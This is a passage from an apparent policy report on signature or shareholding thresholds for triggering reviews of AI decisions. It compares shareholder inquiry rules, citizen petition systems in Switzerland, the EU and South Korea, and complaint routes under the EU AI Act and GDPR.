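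Applicants must first put their objections to the company in writing. The court can then order an inquiry if it finds well-founded reasons to doubt the correctness of the company's policy, a test that sounds easier to satisfy than the German one. It considers whether there was misconduct and what remedies to impose only in a second phase, though it can order immediate measures in the meantime.

A dispute over the fashion company Gucci shows why the order of these steps matters. To fend off its rival LVMH, Gucci had issued a large number of shares to a friendly investor without asking its shareholders. In 1999 the Enterprise Section ruled that this was misconduct but refused to cancel the shares because undoing the deal would be too burdensome. The Dutch Supreme Court later set the ruling aside because the lower court had found misconduct without first holding an inquiry. The first ruling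 also shows that a finding can come too late to undo the harm, as it would if a job had already been filled.

### Why low thresholds may not be enough

Shareholders can sometimes skip the investigation and sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. *Why do Shareholder Derivative Suits Remain Rare in Continental Europe?* (Gelter, 2011) compiles the available counts. Shareholders brought 137 such suits in the US state of Delaware in 1998 and 1999. Germany had only two published cases between 1965 and 1999 in which a court awarded damages after shareholders had pushed for the claim.

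The 2005 reform opened German derivative suits to holders of 1% of the capital too. By 2011, commentators had found three cases, all fairly insignificant. Gelter's explanation is that any one of several obstacles can be enough to deter shareholders. They may own too little to qualify, face the other side's legal costs if they lose, be unable to hire a lawyer who is paid only for winning, have to advance court fees, or lack access to the company's records. The law may also bar them from suing the person responsible.

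This is a reason not to focus too much on the percentage in an AI rule. If people can reach the threshold but can't afford the case or see the evidence, lowering the threshold will change little. German experience fits that view, though three suits in six years are too few to separate the causes.

Gelter also cautions against reading too much into the low numbers. Shareholders who can't easily bring a derivative suit take what he calls the "path of least resistance", such as challenging a shareholder resolution in Germany, joining a criminal case in France or requesting an inquiry in the Netherlands. Low use of an AI trigger could likewise mean that people went to court or the press instead.

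### Shareholder proposals about AI

Shareholders of American companies have the more modest right to put a proposal to the other shareholders. Most shareholders vote by proxy, using a form the company sends out before its annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, requires public companies to include a shareholder's proposal in the materials they send with the form if the proposal meets certain conditions.

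According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a shareholder who submits a proposal must have held shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting statement can't exceed 500 words, and the shareholder or a representative must present it at the meeting. Someone who has held $2,000 of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, for three years can put a proposal to all the shareholders of a company worth trillions of dollars. The threshold is very low, but the proposal leads to a vote rather than an investigation.

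The rule gets stricter when shareholders resubmit a proposal. Under the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), a company can leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on the subject in the past five years and the latest vote, held within the past three years, showed too little support. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more. An AI trigger could use the same design, with a low threshold for a first petition and higher ones for repeats, though it would need an exception for new evidence.

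Shareholders have used the rule to submit proposals about AI, but support for them has fallen. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends to investors how to vote, covers votes at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2026 the number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time. Their average support was 7.6%, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

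The most popular AI proposal of 2026 received 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, while similar ones received 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Its backers asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres, according to Insurance Journal (2026). All three boards opposed these proposals, arguing that they already disclosed enough. Proposals more closely related to AI decisions have done no better. Amazon's shareholders rejected one in 2025 for stronger board oversight of AI-related human-rights risks, GeekWire reports. In 2026, a proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI oversight received 3.7%.

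These percentages understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold special shares with ten votes each. The founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet while owning less than a fifth of each company's economic value. A proposal for both companies to assess the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI won 10.2% of the vote at Meta and 12.3% at Alphabet, after similar results the year before. Because it fell short of 15% on its second vote, either company could leave it out of the next ballot. But if the founders voted against it, about 26% of the other votes at each company supported it, enough to pass even the 25% test.

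A trigger for AI decisions would have the same flaw if the people who run a system counted towards the base. A developer's staff also use its model, for example, and including them would raise the number of signatures everyone else needs.

A large minority vote doesn't legally oblige a company to do anything. By some estimates 98% of proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. Any pressure comes from other investors. Glass Lewis expects a board to respond in some way, such as by talking to shareholders, once a proposal gets more than 30% of the vote. In 2000 its main competitor, Institutional Shareholder Services, began recommending that shareholders withhold votes from directors whose companies had failed to carry out proposals with majority support. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that companies carried out more than 40% of majority-backed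 proposals after 2002, nearly double the earlier share. None of the AI proposals at the three companies in 2026 came near 30%.

Some proposals succeed without a vote. In 2021, proposers withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals before the meeting, which often means the company had agreed to do something in return. An AI developer might similarly fix a fault to avoid a review, which would be good for the people who signed the petition. But many shareholder settlements are private, and nobody keeps a central record of them. If an AI petition could end in a private deal, other people harmed by the same fault might never hear of it.

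### When companies control the threshold

Rule 14a-8 may not last much longer. For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff whether they objected. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025. They stopped altogether on August 14, 2026, according to Keel, May and Pustulka (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

Amazon's record suggests how much screening by SEC staff mattered. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the proposers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Some of the seven may have deserved exclusion, but no regulator checked. An AI trigger would be similarly weak if the developer could decide which petitions were valid.

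Shareholder proposals have also become less common. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, and that only about 7% of the proposals voted on won a majority. The Forum's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) counts 334 proposals that went to a vote in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier.

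On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule entirely in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). It argued that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and intrudes on matters that belong to the states. If the rule is rescinded, state law and each company's own documents will determine whether shareholders can make proposals. The SEC's proposal would also let management vote investors' shares on more of the proposals it had left off the form, unless those investors opted out. Investors who did not respond would then help management, much as people who do not respond can count against a petition.

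In *Lobby Day*, the investor advocate McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, notes that the SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, and that the SEC puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 annual meetings.

A 2025 Texas law, summarised by the Texas Senate, lets eligible companies opt into a much higher threshold for shareholder proposals than the federal rule sets. A shareholder must hold $1 million in shares or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The Texas Legislature justified the change as a way to reduce frivolous proposals. Investors can combine their holdings, but it would take 500 people with $2,000 each to reach $1 million, while any one of them could submit a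 proposal alone under the federal rule.

Another Texas law from the same year lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla set its minimum at 3% the day after the governor signed the law, when that stake was worth about $30 billion, according to an opinion piece in The Texas Lawbook. According to the same piece, the three largest fund managers, among the few investors with holdings that large, have brought only two such suits between them. Tesla previously had no minimum, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*, and its shareholders later voted down a proposal to repeal the new one.

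*Lessons from ExxonMobil* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the companies that moved their legal home to Texas early, many of them controlled by a founder or another dominant shareholder, often adopted both thresholds. These were also the companies where outside shareholders had the least power to object. If an AI law let developers set their own thresholds, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to set them high.

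### Counting shares and counting people

Under most shareholder rules, investors' right to request an investigation depends on how much of the company they own. One investor with a tenth of a British company's shares can request an inspection alone, while 199 people with a few shares each can't. An investor who falls short of the threshold can buy more shares. One reason to favour large shareholders is that those who start a pointless investigation lose money if it damages the business, and the more they own, the more they lose. People who sign a petition about an AI system have no such stake, which is one argument for asking them for some evidence.

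Most people affected by an AI decision own no shares in the company that made it, and government agencies have no shares to buy. Shareholders may even gain from faulty decisions, since an insurer that wrongly refuses claims saves money, at least until somebody sues. A patient could buy shares in the insurer and wait three years to make a proposal, but Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude proposals that pursue a personal grievance or an interest that other shareholders don't share. That exclusion would cover many complaints from people harmed by an AI system.

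Some company laws let people other than shareholders apply for an investigation, such as unions in the Netherlands and creditors in Ireland. These laws define who can apply by their relationship to the company, and a rule on AI decisions would have to do the same.

British companies without shares count each member once, which is the closest match to how an AI trigger would count people. Parliament set their threshold at one fifth of the members in 1862 and has not changed it, although the threshold for shareholders has halved. A club whose members know one another might reach one fifth. At the benefits agency, one fifth of the 20,000 refused claimants is 4,000 people, more than the 3,000 whom the system wronged. British law also offers a fixed alternative of 200 members, but only to companies with shares. At the agency, that would require 1% of the refused claimants.

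## What do citizen petition and initiative rules show?

Petition rules usually count each signer once, as a trigger for reviewing AI decisions would, and some governments have recorded the results for decades. In three well-documented examples, enough signatures can lead to a binding vote in Switzerland, an official answer from the European Union or an investigation in South Korea. These systems require a much smaller share of voters when signers have less power over the outcome.

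| System | Signatures | Approximate share of voters | What signers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss popular initiative | 100,000 in 18 months | 2% | A binding vote on a constitutional amendment |
| Swiss optional referendum | 50,000 in 100 days | 1% | A binding vote on a new law |
| European Citizens' Initiative | 1 million in a year | 0.3% | A formal answer from the European Commission |
| South Korean audit request | 300 | 0.0007% | A decision on whether to investigate |

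### Binding votes in Switzerland

Swiss citizens can propose an amendment to the federal constitution through a popular initiative. Parliament can't alter the text, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a fact sheet from the parliament's staff, but it can recommend that voters accept or reject the initiative and can offer a counter-proposal. It can also declare an initiative invalid, for instance if the parts have no real connection, but it has declared only four wholly invalid and one partly invalid. An amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states.

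In the 2019–2023 term, the Swiss parliament dealt with 22 initiatives. Voters rejected 13 and accepted four. The organisers withdrew the other five after parliament offered a counter-proposal to each. American shareholders also withdraw proposals in return for concessions, but they often settle in private, while the Swiss parliament debates and publishes its offers. An AI trigger could allow settlements if the offers are also debated and published.

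The process can take almost five years, including the time for collecting signatures. Once organisers have filed the signatures, Parliament has 30 months to deal with the initiative, and the vote can follow up to ten months later. By then, the benefits agency might have replaced the software people were complaining about.

Opponents of a new law have a faster option, the optional referendum. Under this rule, 50,000 voters or eight cantons can force a vote if they request it within 100 days of the law's publication (Parlamentsdienste, *Faktenblatt Referendum*, 2024). Most such laws can't take effect until the vote is over. Of the 244 acts of parliament that opponents could have challenged in the 2019–2023 term, only 21 went to a vote, and voters rejected eight.

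The optional referendum may have changed the other 223 acts too. Swissinfo credits it with pushing the government and parliament to seek compromises so that discontented citizens would not launch one. If developers likewise fixed faults to avoid a review, a count of reviews would understate an AI trigger's influence, though a useless rule would also produce a low count.

Swiss rules require a fixed number of signatures, so the share of voters needed falls as the electorate grows. The 50,000 signatures required in 1891 were 8% of voters, according to Le News' *Chart of the week the rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022), and today's 100,000 are 2%. Voters approved the increase to 100,000 in 1977, six years after women gained the national vote, which roughly doubled the electorate. Initiatives averaged less than one a year before 1970 and have averaged more than four a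 year since 2000.

The falling share may not have caused the rise, though some Swiss politicians want a higher threshold. Swissinfo cites two studies that found no obvious link between a canton's population and the number of initiatives reaching a vote there. Referendums have also become more common under an unchanged threshold. Seven went to a vote in the 2007–2011 term and 21 in 2019–2023, a much faster increase than population growth can explain. Three of the 21 concerned the country's Covid-19 law, so part of the rise came from an unusually divisive subject.

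### Official answers in the European Union

The European Citizens' Initiative lets citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. According to an overview by the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2026), an EU information service, at least seven organisers from seven member states must collect a million signatures within a year, including a minimum number in each of at least seven states. A million is about 0.3% of the EU's roughly 360 million voters.

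The seven-state requirement stops one large country from using the procedure alone. A similar requirement for AI decisions would often be a mistake, because a faulty system may operate in only one country or region.

Fourteen European citizens' initiatives succeeded between April 2012 and February 2026. The European Commission received another on November 12, 2026, which calls for suspending the EU's association agreement with Israel. Most attempts fail, and Soler (2025) reported in *With fewer than 10% answered* that only 10 of 144 proposals had received a response from the Commission.

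Seven of the fourteen successful organisers reported more than €280,000 in funding, and one reported €2.2 million. Another reported none, while a campaign that did not succeed reported about €730,000. With so few cases, it's hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of a cause's popularity, but a threshold of a million signatures favours people who can run a professional campaign.

The Commission must answer a successful initiative within six months but doesn't have to propose a law. *End the Cage Age* collected 1.4 million signatures, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban on cage farming by the end of 2023. The Commission still had not done so in 2026, according to The Good Lobby's *My Voice My Choice wins but other ECI still await*, and the organisers have taken it to the EU's Court of Justice. *My Voice, My Choice* asked for EU support for access to abortion.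 In its reply, adopted in February 2026, the Commission didn't create a new fund but said that member states could use an existing one (European Commission, 2026).

Other campaigns have had more effect. The Brussels Times' *European Citizens' Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026) reports the Commission's view that initiatives on bees, drinking water and shark fins led to EU laws. In June 2026 the Commission presented a plan to phase out animal testing in chemical safety assessments, in response to an initiative on cosmetics.

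A right to an answer therefore has some value, but the deadline covers only the answer. An AI regulator could likewise reply on time, promise an inquiry and never start it. A statute would need a second deadline for the review itself, preferably one that a court could enforce.

Campaigners have also used the procedure for AI. *Reclaim Your Face*, an initiative against biometric mass surveillance, fell short of a million signatures. On October 6, 2026, the Commission registered an initiative for a European digital space for "Sovereign AI Governance". Its organisers have six months from registration to start collecting signatures, so it has no result yet.

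### Investigations in South Korea

In South Korea, 300 citizens can ask the Board of Audit and Inspection, the national audit office, to investigate a public body. The country has roughly 44 million voters, so that is about one in 150,000. Of the three systems, this is the most similar to a minority trigger for AI decisions, because signers ask only for an investigation.

Park, writing from within Korea's audit board in *Board of Audit and Inspection of Korea (BAI) Audit Request System*, describes two kinds of audit request. A citizens' request covers illegal acts and corruption, and a committee of four outside experts and three board executives decides whether to accept it. A public interest request also covers unfair conduct, and local councils and civic groups can make one. The board alone decides whether to accept it. The exclusions include matters already before a court, as Kim, in *[News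 Terms] Public Audit Filed Due to Neglect of Jeonse Fraud Victims*, explains.

Despite the low threshold, the board receives only about 20 to 40 citizens' requests a year in a country of more than 50 million people. Public interest requests are more common and rose from 16 in 1996 to 170 in 2020. As with Minnesota's environmental petitions, the work of preparing a request probably deters more people than the signature requirement does.

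Few requests lead to an audit. Park counts 64 audits from 400 requests between 2002 and 2017, or 16%. Park labels these public interest requests, but the total fits citizens' requests much better, because the board received 126 public interest requests in 2005 alone. Lee, in *Assemblyman So Byeong-cheol Files National Audit Request*, reports a lower rate for citizens' requests, about one in ten, from figures that a member of parliament released in 2020. The rate for public interest requests averaged 21% over ten years and fell to 7% in 2020.

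The member of parliament blamed overly strict screening. Another possible reason is that many requests concern local disputes that an auditor can't settle, such as where to put a landfill. The committee with a majority of outsiders did not accept a larger share than the board did alone, though it handles a narrower range of complaints. So letting outside experts screen requests may not be enough to make an AI regulator more willing to open reviews.

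The board was also slow. The committee is supposed to decide within 30 days, but from 2015 to 2020 it met that deadline only about half the time. The average audit began more than four months after the request and took another three months.

In Jangjeom, a village of 99 people near a fertiliser factory, an audit came too late for officials to be disciplined. Residents began complaining to the city about the factory's smell in 2013, and the city said there was no environmental problem. By 2017, 22 residents had developed cancer and 14 of them had died. In April 2019, residents requested an audit of the city and provincial governments. The board found that official negligence had contributed to the cancer cluster and recommended disciplining those responsible, but Lee reports that the time limit had already expired.

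The villagers could not have supplied 300 signatures alone, but any adult citizen can sign, so a small group can collect signatures from outsiders. If a rule for AI decisions allowed only affected people to sign, it would need a lower threshold, or a way for an organisation to make the request, to cover a case like this. Seoul's own audit scheme has both. According to Jo's *Seoul City Lowers 'Citizen Audit' Request Age to 18*, 50 signatures are enough, as is a request from a civic organisation with at least 100 regular members. Foreign residents can also sign, so the scheme is open to people who are subject to the city's decisions but may have no vote.

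An audit request can also reach powerful officials. The campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and other citizens requested an audit of the presidential office's move, and the committee accepted part of the request. Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection Confirms Legal Violations in Presidential Office Relocation* reports that the board found breaches of the law and demanded the dismissal of a senior security official. The board extended the audit seven times, and it took a year and eight months, according to the article.

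### What a lower threshold does

The best evidence on thresholds comes from German towns, where citizens can petition for a local referendum. A successful referendum in Bavaria has the same force as a council resolution, according to BayernPortal's *Citizens' petition and referendum in the municipality; implementation*. The share of voters who must sign a petition drops at certain population sizes. In Bavaria, for example, it drops from 10% to 9% once a town has more than 10,000 inhabitants.

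In *Signature requirements and citizen initiatives*, Arnold and Freier (2015) used these drops in the signature requirement as a natural experiment, with a method called regression discontinuity. Towns just above and just below a population limit should be much alike apart from the rule, so a jump in petitions at the limit is probably an effect of the rule. They found that cutting the requirement by one percentage point raised the chance of a petition in a given town and year by 8 to 10 percentage points, or nearly one extra petition per town over ten years.

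The effect is large, and the design is much stronger than a comparison of places that differ in many other ways. But other rules, such as council size, often change at population limits too, and could account for part of the jump. The result also applies only to towns near those limits and to small changes in the requirement, so a legislature can't use it to predict what would happen if it cut a national threshold from 5% to 0.1%. Finally, the study counts petitions without showing whether the extra ones were justified.

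German petitioners were also seeking a vote that could overrule the council. People might be less eager to sign for a review that could end with no change, so an AI threshold might have less effect.

Lower petition requirements do not necessarily lead to more petitions, even in theory. Barankay's *Political Activism When Voters Have a Limited Attention Span* shows that they increase activity in models where the disputed policy stays the same. But if officials expect a petition because the requirements are low, and change the policy first, there may be nothing left to petition about.

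In *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative* (1995), the economist John Matsusaka compared three decades of American state budgets. States that allowed initiatives spent about 4% less per person than other states, and the difference was smaller where the signature requirement was higher. Legislatures may have held down spending partly because they knew that voters could otherwise limit it by initiative.

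### Who benefits from initiatives?

American initiatives often depend on paid signature collectors. Colorado once banned paying them, but the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988). In California, an initiative for an ordinary law currently needs 546,651 signatures, which is 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor and about 2.4% of registered voters. At, say, $10 a signature, that would cost about $5.5 million. A rich sponsor can pay to collect that many signatures from people who have barely heard of the issue, while a popular cause without money may never qualify.

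Critics have argued that initiatives now serve the interest groups they were meant to restrain. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber (1999) tested this in *The Populist Paradox*, using campaign finance records from 168 measures in eight states and a survey of interest groups. She found that business groups had trouble passing new laws by initiative, however much they spent, while measures supported mainly by citizen groups passed more often. Spending was more useful for defeating measures than for passing them.

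Matsusaka asked whether initiatives produced the policies that most people wanted. *For the Many or the Few* (2004) found that initiatives had led states to spend less, to move spending from state to local government, and to rely more on fees than on broad taxes. Opinion surveys showed majority support for all three changes. *Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka, 2010) compared laws with public opinion on ten issues across the 50 states. State policy matched the majority view only 59% of the time, and more often in states with initiatives.

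These findings are compatible, although Gerber studied who backs and wins campaigns while Matsusaka studied how initiatives affect policy. In both accounts, the majority vote that follows the signatures protects against a rich sponsor, because voters can reject a measure that a company paid to put in front of them. A minority trigger has no such vote, so the same sponsor could start a review that most people think is pointless. The American evidence is reassuring about initiatives but gives much less support to an AI trigger, which would have to rely on screening instead of voters to stop such requests.

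Sponsors may also benefit from an initiative that fails. In a study of a Romanian case, Giugăl, Guțoiu and Secăreanu note that parties increasingly sponsor citizen initiatives to draw attention to their favourite issues and attract voters, though evidence that this wins votes is lacking. Likewise, a competitor might care more about the news that an AI product is under review than about the review's findings.

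### AI on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states considered 41 local measures on the data centres that run AI systems, and they limited development in 40 of them. Sanchez (2026) reports these unofficial results in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* and notes that three more votes were due in December. Ohio had 21 of the measures. About 80% of voters in Trenton approved a ban on facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, and 55% in Grove City voted to require a public vote on large projects.

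Citizens started most of these contests. In a September count, 31 of 38 measures had qualified through petitions. By early October, opponents had also begun 42 attempts to recall a total of 80 local officials over data centre projects. *Citizen-led petitions target Weld, Greeley actions* (Heltzell, 2026) reports that petitioners in Weld County, Colorado, handed in tens of thousands of signatures against data centres.

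Sanchez suspects that residents turn to ballots when ordinary planning looks closed to them. In Palm Beach County, Florida, officials first listed a proposed data centre among routine items for quick approval. Residents asked for "real information", and the commissioners rejected the project after a meeting of more than 12 hours. But Sanchez doesn't think ballots are a good way to plan land use, because voters can't work out noise limits or water sources in a yes-or-no vote.

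The 40 victories show that petitions can change policy on AI infrastructure, but they are limited evidence of how petitions would work for AI decisions. A data centre is visible to a whole town, and most residents may share the same objection. By contrast, most of the benefit claimants in the earlier example never encountered the fault.

A petition in Colorado Springs is more relevant because it concerns the use of an automated system. The proposed ordinance would ban city-operated cameras that read licence plates. Vanderburg (2026), in *Proposed ordinance could ban city-operated ALPR cameras in Colorado Springs*, reported that organisers would start collecting signatures in September for the April 2027 city election. In early December, several groups in the city were still collecting signatures for that ballot, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *Colorado Springs voters could decide on new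 water rule for development*. Voters had not yet decided on the camera ban.

Henry (2026) reports in *Colorado Springs water use petition cleared to gather signatures* that another proposal for the same ballot, on water use, needs nearly 25,000 valid signatures. That is about 5% of the city's residents, and the camera petition presumably needs a similar number. Fort Collins, also in Colorado, got rid of its cameras without a ballot. Baker (2026) reports in *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance, directs data collection to stop* that the city council voted 6–1 in June 2026 to cancel the contract with the cameras' supplier, Flock Safety, after residents raised privacy objections.

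In California, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative on AI and children in 2025, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals, which included independent safety audits of AI products. The sponsors then appear to have pursued legislation instead of a place on the November ballot. The merger may have improved the measure's chances, but it also let OpenAI help write rules that would apply to it before any voter had signed the petition.

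### Why an investigation needs fewer signatures

An initiative can change the law for everyone, including people who never signed or voted. Once it is on the ballot, the whole electorate has to study the question and both sides have to pay for a campaign. Those are good reasons to require signatures from 1% or 2% of voters first. By contrast, a review takes up a regulator's and a developer's time, and it doesn't change the decision unless someone with the authority to do so acts on the findings.

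*Beyond the reach of the people* (Moeckli, 2025) explains that international law does not require countries to allow citizens' initiatives, but countries that do allow them may not impose "unreasonable restrictions" on them. That duty probably does not extend to requests for review of AI decisions, but the test is a useful, if loose, parallel, because a threshold that is reasonable for amending a constitution may be too high for opening a review.

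At the benefits agency, Switzerland's 2% threshold would require signatures from 4,000 of the 200,000 claimants, but the system had wronged only 3,000. South Korea's threshold of 300 would require one in ten of the people wronged to sign. There would again be a case for a higher threshold if the signatures also suspended the system, as a Minnesota petition suspends a building project.

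## What can affected people trigger under AI and platform law today?

In the European Union (EU), one person can complain about an AI system, whereas a South Korean audit request needs 300 signatures. But the authority that receives the complaint usually has no duty to investigate, however many people complain. Under EU law, who makes a request matters more than how many people make it. An approved consumer group can take a company to court, and one regulator can require another to reply by a fixed date.

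### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Complainants don't have to show that the system affected them. The current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the authority to take complaints into account in its supervision and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to investigate a complaint or explain why it didn't act.

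If 1,000 refused claimants complained about the benefits agency's software, the authority would therefore owe them no more under Article 85 than it would owe a single claimant. But their complaints might count as evidence under Article 79, which requires an authority to evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A thousand similar complaints would make it harder for the authority to deny having such a reason. As in Germany's special audit, the facts matter more than the numbers, but a German court judges the facts, while here the authority judges them itself.

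Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have stronger powers. Under Article 77 they can ask for the documentation on certain high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest duties. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, the body can ask for a test of the system, and the market surveillance authority must organise one within a reasonable time. Claimants can't demand this test themselves, however many they are, so their best move may be to persuade an equality body to ask for it.

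While negotiating the AI Act, legislators considered amendments that recognised harm to "groups of persons". In *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*, Nikiforov objected that the amendments never defined a group and left it unclear how a group would obtain redress. Article 85 as adopted mentions only natural and legal persons.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system demand an explanation from the organisation that used it. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Each person has to ask separately, but the right could still help a group. If a few hundred claimants compared their explanations, they might well discover, for example, that they all had irregular incomes.

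### Which parts of the AI Act apply in December 2026?

A complaint has to allege a breach, and the duties that matter most to refused claimants don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems that decide who gets public benefits are also in this category. The new date for high-risk AI built into products is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

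Other parts are in force:

- The ban on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.
- A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. The Commission counts it as a ninth prohibition, while the law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), counts two new ones.
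- Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes.
- The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since the same date. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

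A refused claimant can complain today, but a complaint that the software misreads irregular income probably wouldn't allege a breach of any part of the Act now in force. The requirement that high-risk systems be accurate doesn't apply for another year. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it's doubtful that it will be much use before then.

Some people may also have had nowhere to send a complaint. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not named its national supervisor.

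### Complaints to the AI Office

With some exceptions, the July amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office may use its powers after an Article 85 complaint about one of these systems, but it doesn't have to.

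A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to assess the case. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to act or explain why it won't. This is the only fixed deadline in this part of the Act for deciding whether to look into a suspected breach, and a request from a single authority triggers it. The Office replies to the authority's country, not to the people whose complaints may have prompted the request.

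Companies that build products on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, have a separate right to complain about the model's developer. The European Commission has a complaint form. Complainants must identify themselves and receive a reference number. The Act's scientific panel can also alert the Office, but neither route is open to ordinary users of a model.

If a downstream provider's complaint leads the European Commission to open proceedings against a developer, the Commission must let the provider give its views before closing the case. This rule, in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has been in force since August 10, but it doesn't help the provider if the Commission never opens proceedings. EU competition law gives complainants a stronger right. The Commission must tell a formal complainant why it intends to reject a complaint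 and consider the reply, even if it hasn't opened a case. A trigger for reviewing AI decisions could include the same duty, which discourages officials from quietly closing a file.

A second set of rules, still in draft, will govern proceedings about the AI systems that the Office supervises directly. The Commission published the draft on October 12, 2026, took comments until November 9 and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft covers the accused company's access to the evidence, the protection of business secrets and the time limits for fines. It doesn't appear to give complainants a hearing or a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for stronger protection for third parties who supply information.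 This protection would help frightened witnesses, but it wouldn't oblige the Office to investigate.

### Data protection complaints

Refused claimants have better prospects under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Anyone can complain to a data protection authority about the use of their own personal data. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. The authority can meet that deadline with a progress report, so a decision may take longer.

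The EU's Court of Justice has made authorities' duty to examine complaints fairly strong. In December 2023, in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that national courts must be able to fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. In September 2024, it held that an authority that finds a breach doesn't always have to order a remedy. A single complainant can therefore insist on an examination but not on a particular outcome, which comes close to a mandatory trigger with a threshold of one.

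The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, although national law can authorise them with safeguards. In another SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might cover a benefit refusal that an official merely signs. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which gives a complaint about misread income a firmer basis than it has under the AI Act.

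Groups are at a disadvantage because each complaint concerns one person's data. The authority can correct that person's record and close the case without checking how many others have the same problem. It may examine the whole system, and a good authority often would, but even many similar complaints don't oblige it to.

Authorities can refuse "excessive" requests, and Austria's refused a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 in about 20 months. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a large number isn't enough to make complaints excessive. The authority must also show that the person meant to abuse the procedure. Under that standard, an authority probably couldn't have refused the near-identical complaints that Maine customers filed about their electricity company, because the customers had a real grievance.

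People can ask a nonprofit organisation to complain for them, and EU countries can also let such organisations act without being asked. On June 6, 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed such complaints in 11 countries against Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts. Eight days later, Meta paused the plan in Europe at the request of the Irish authority. The authority had already been talking to Meta, so the complaints may not have been decisive. Meta went ahead with the plan the following year.

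Most complaints move far more slowly, especially if the company is based in another EU country. From April 2027, a regulation adopted in 2025 will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with a possible 12-month extension for complex cases.

### Court actions by approved bodies

Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can sue companies on behalf of consumers to stop an unlawful practice or seek compensation. The directive covers breaches of a long list of consumer laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and now the AI Act.

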